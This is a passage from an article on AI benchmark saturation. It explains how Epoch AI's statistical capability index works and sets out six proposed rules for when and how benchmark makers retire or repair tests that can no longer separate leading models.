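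Those models ranged from very small to very large, which probably made the capability rankings look more alike, because a large model beats a tiny one at nearly everything. The five best models may have quite different strengths.

Epoch AI's index doesn't take a plain average. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

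This method puts old and new models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks. Saturated benchmarks contribute little to the estimates because, in this kind of statistical model, the information one question gives about a model's capability, C, is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the expected score. A question gives about a fifth as much information at an expected score of 95% as at 50%.

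The resulting estimates are still uncertain. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at 155, with a range of 153 to 163, and Gemini 3 Flash at 151, with a range of 146 to 158. These ranges overlap, which the headline scores alone don't show.

### Rules for retirement

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to use tests precise enough to separate the models, refresh the questions, report uncertainty, and decide in advance when they will revise or retire the benchmark. The following rules would put this into practice:

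1. Set a statistical limit before launch. For example, the makers could stop ranking the leaders once a paired test cannot separate first place from fifth in two successive reviews. A fixed limit such as 90% would retire some large benchmarks while they can still separate the leaders.
2. Inspect the remaining failures before deciding. This is cheap near the ceiling, because few failures remain. The reviewers should also check a sample of passes.
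3. Repair the test if most of the failures come from faults. If the models are making real mistakes, keep the cleaned version as a reliability test and add enough questions to measure rare failures.
4. Run the old and new benchmarks on the same models for at least one generation, so that readers can connect the two sets of scores.
5. Mark the old leaderboard clearly. Scale Labs' *Math* page, which used the GSM1k problems, has the label "Deprecated (as of January 2025)".
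6. Keep running the retired test privately. It can no longer show which leading model is best, but if a new version drops from 98% to 90%, its developer knows that something has gone wrong.
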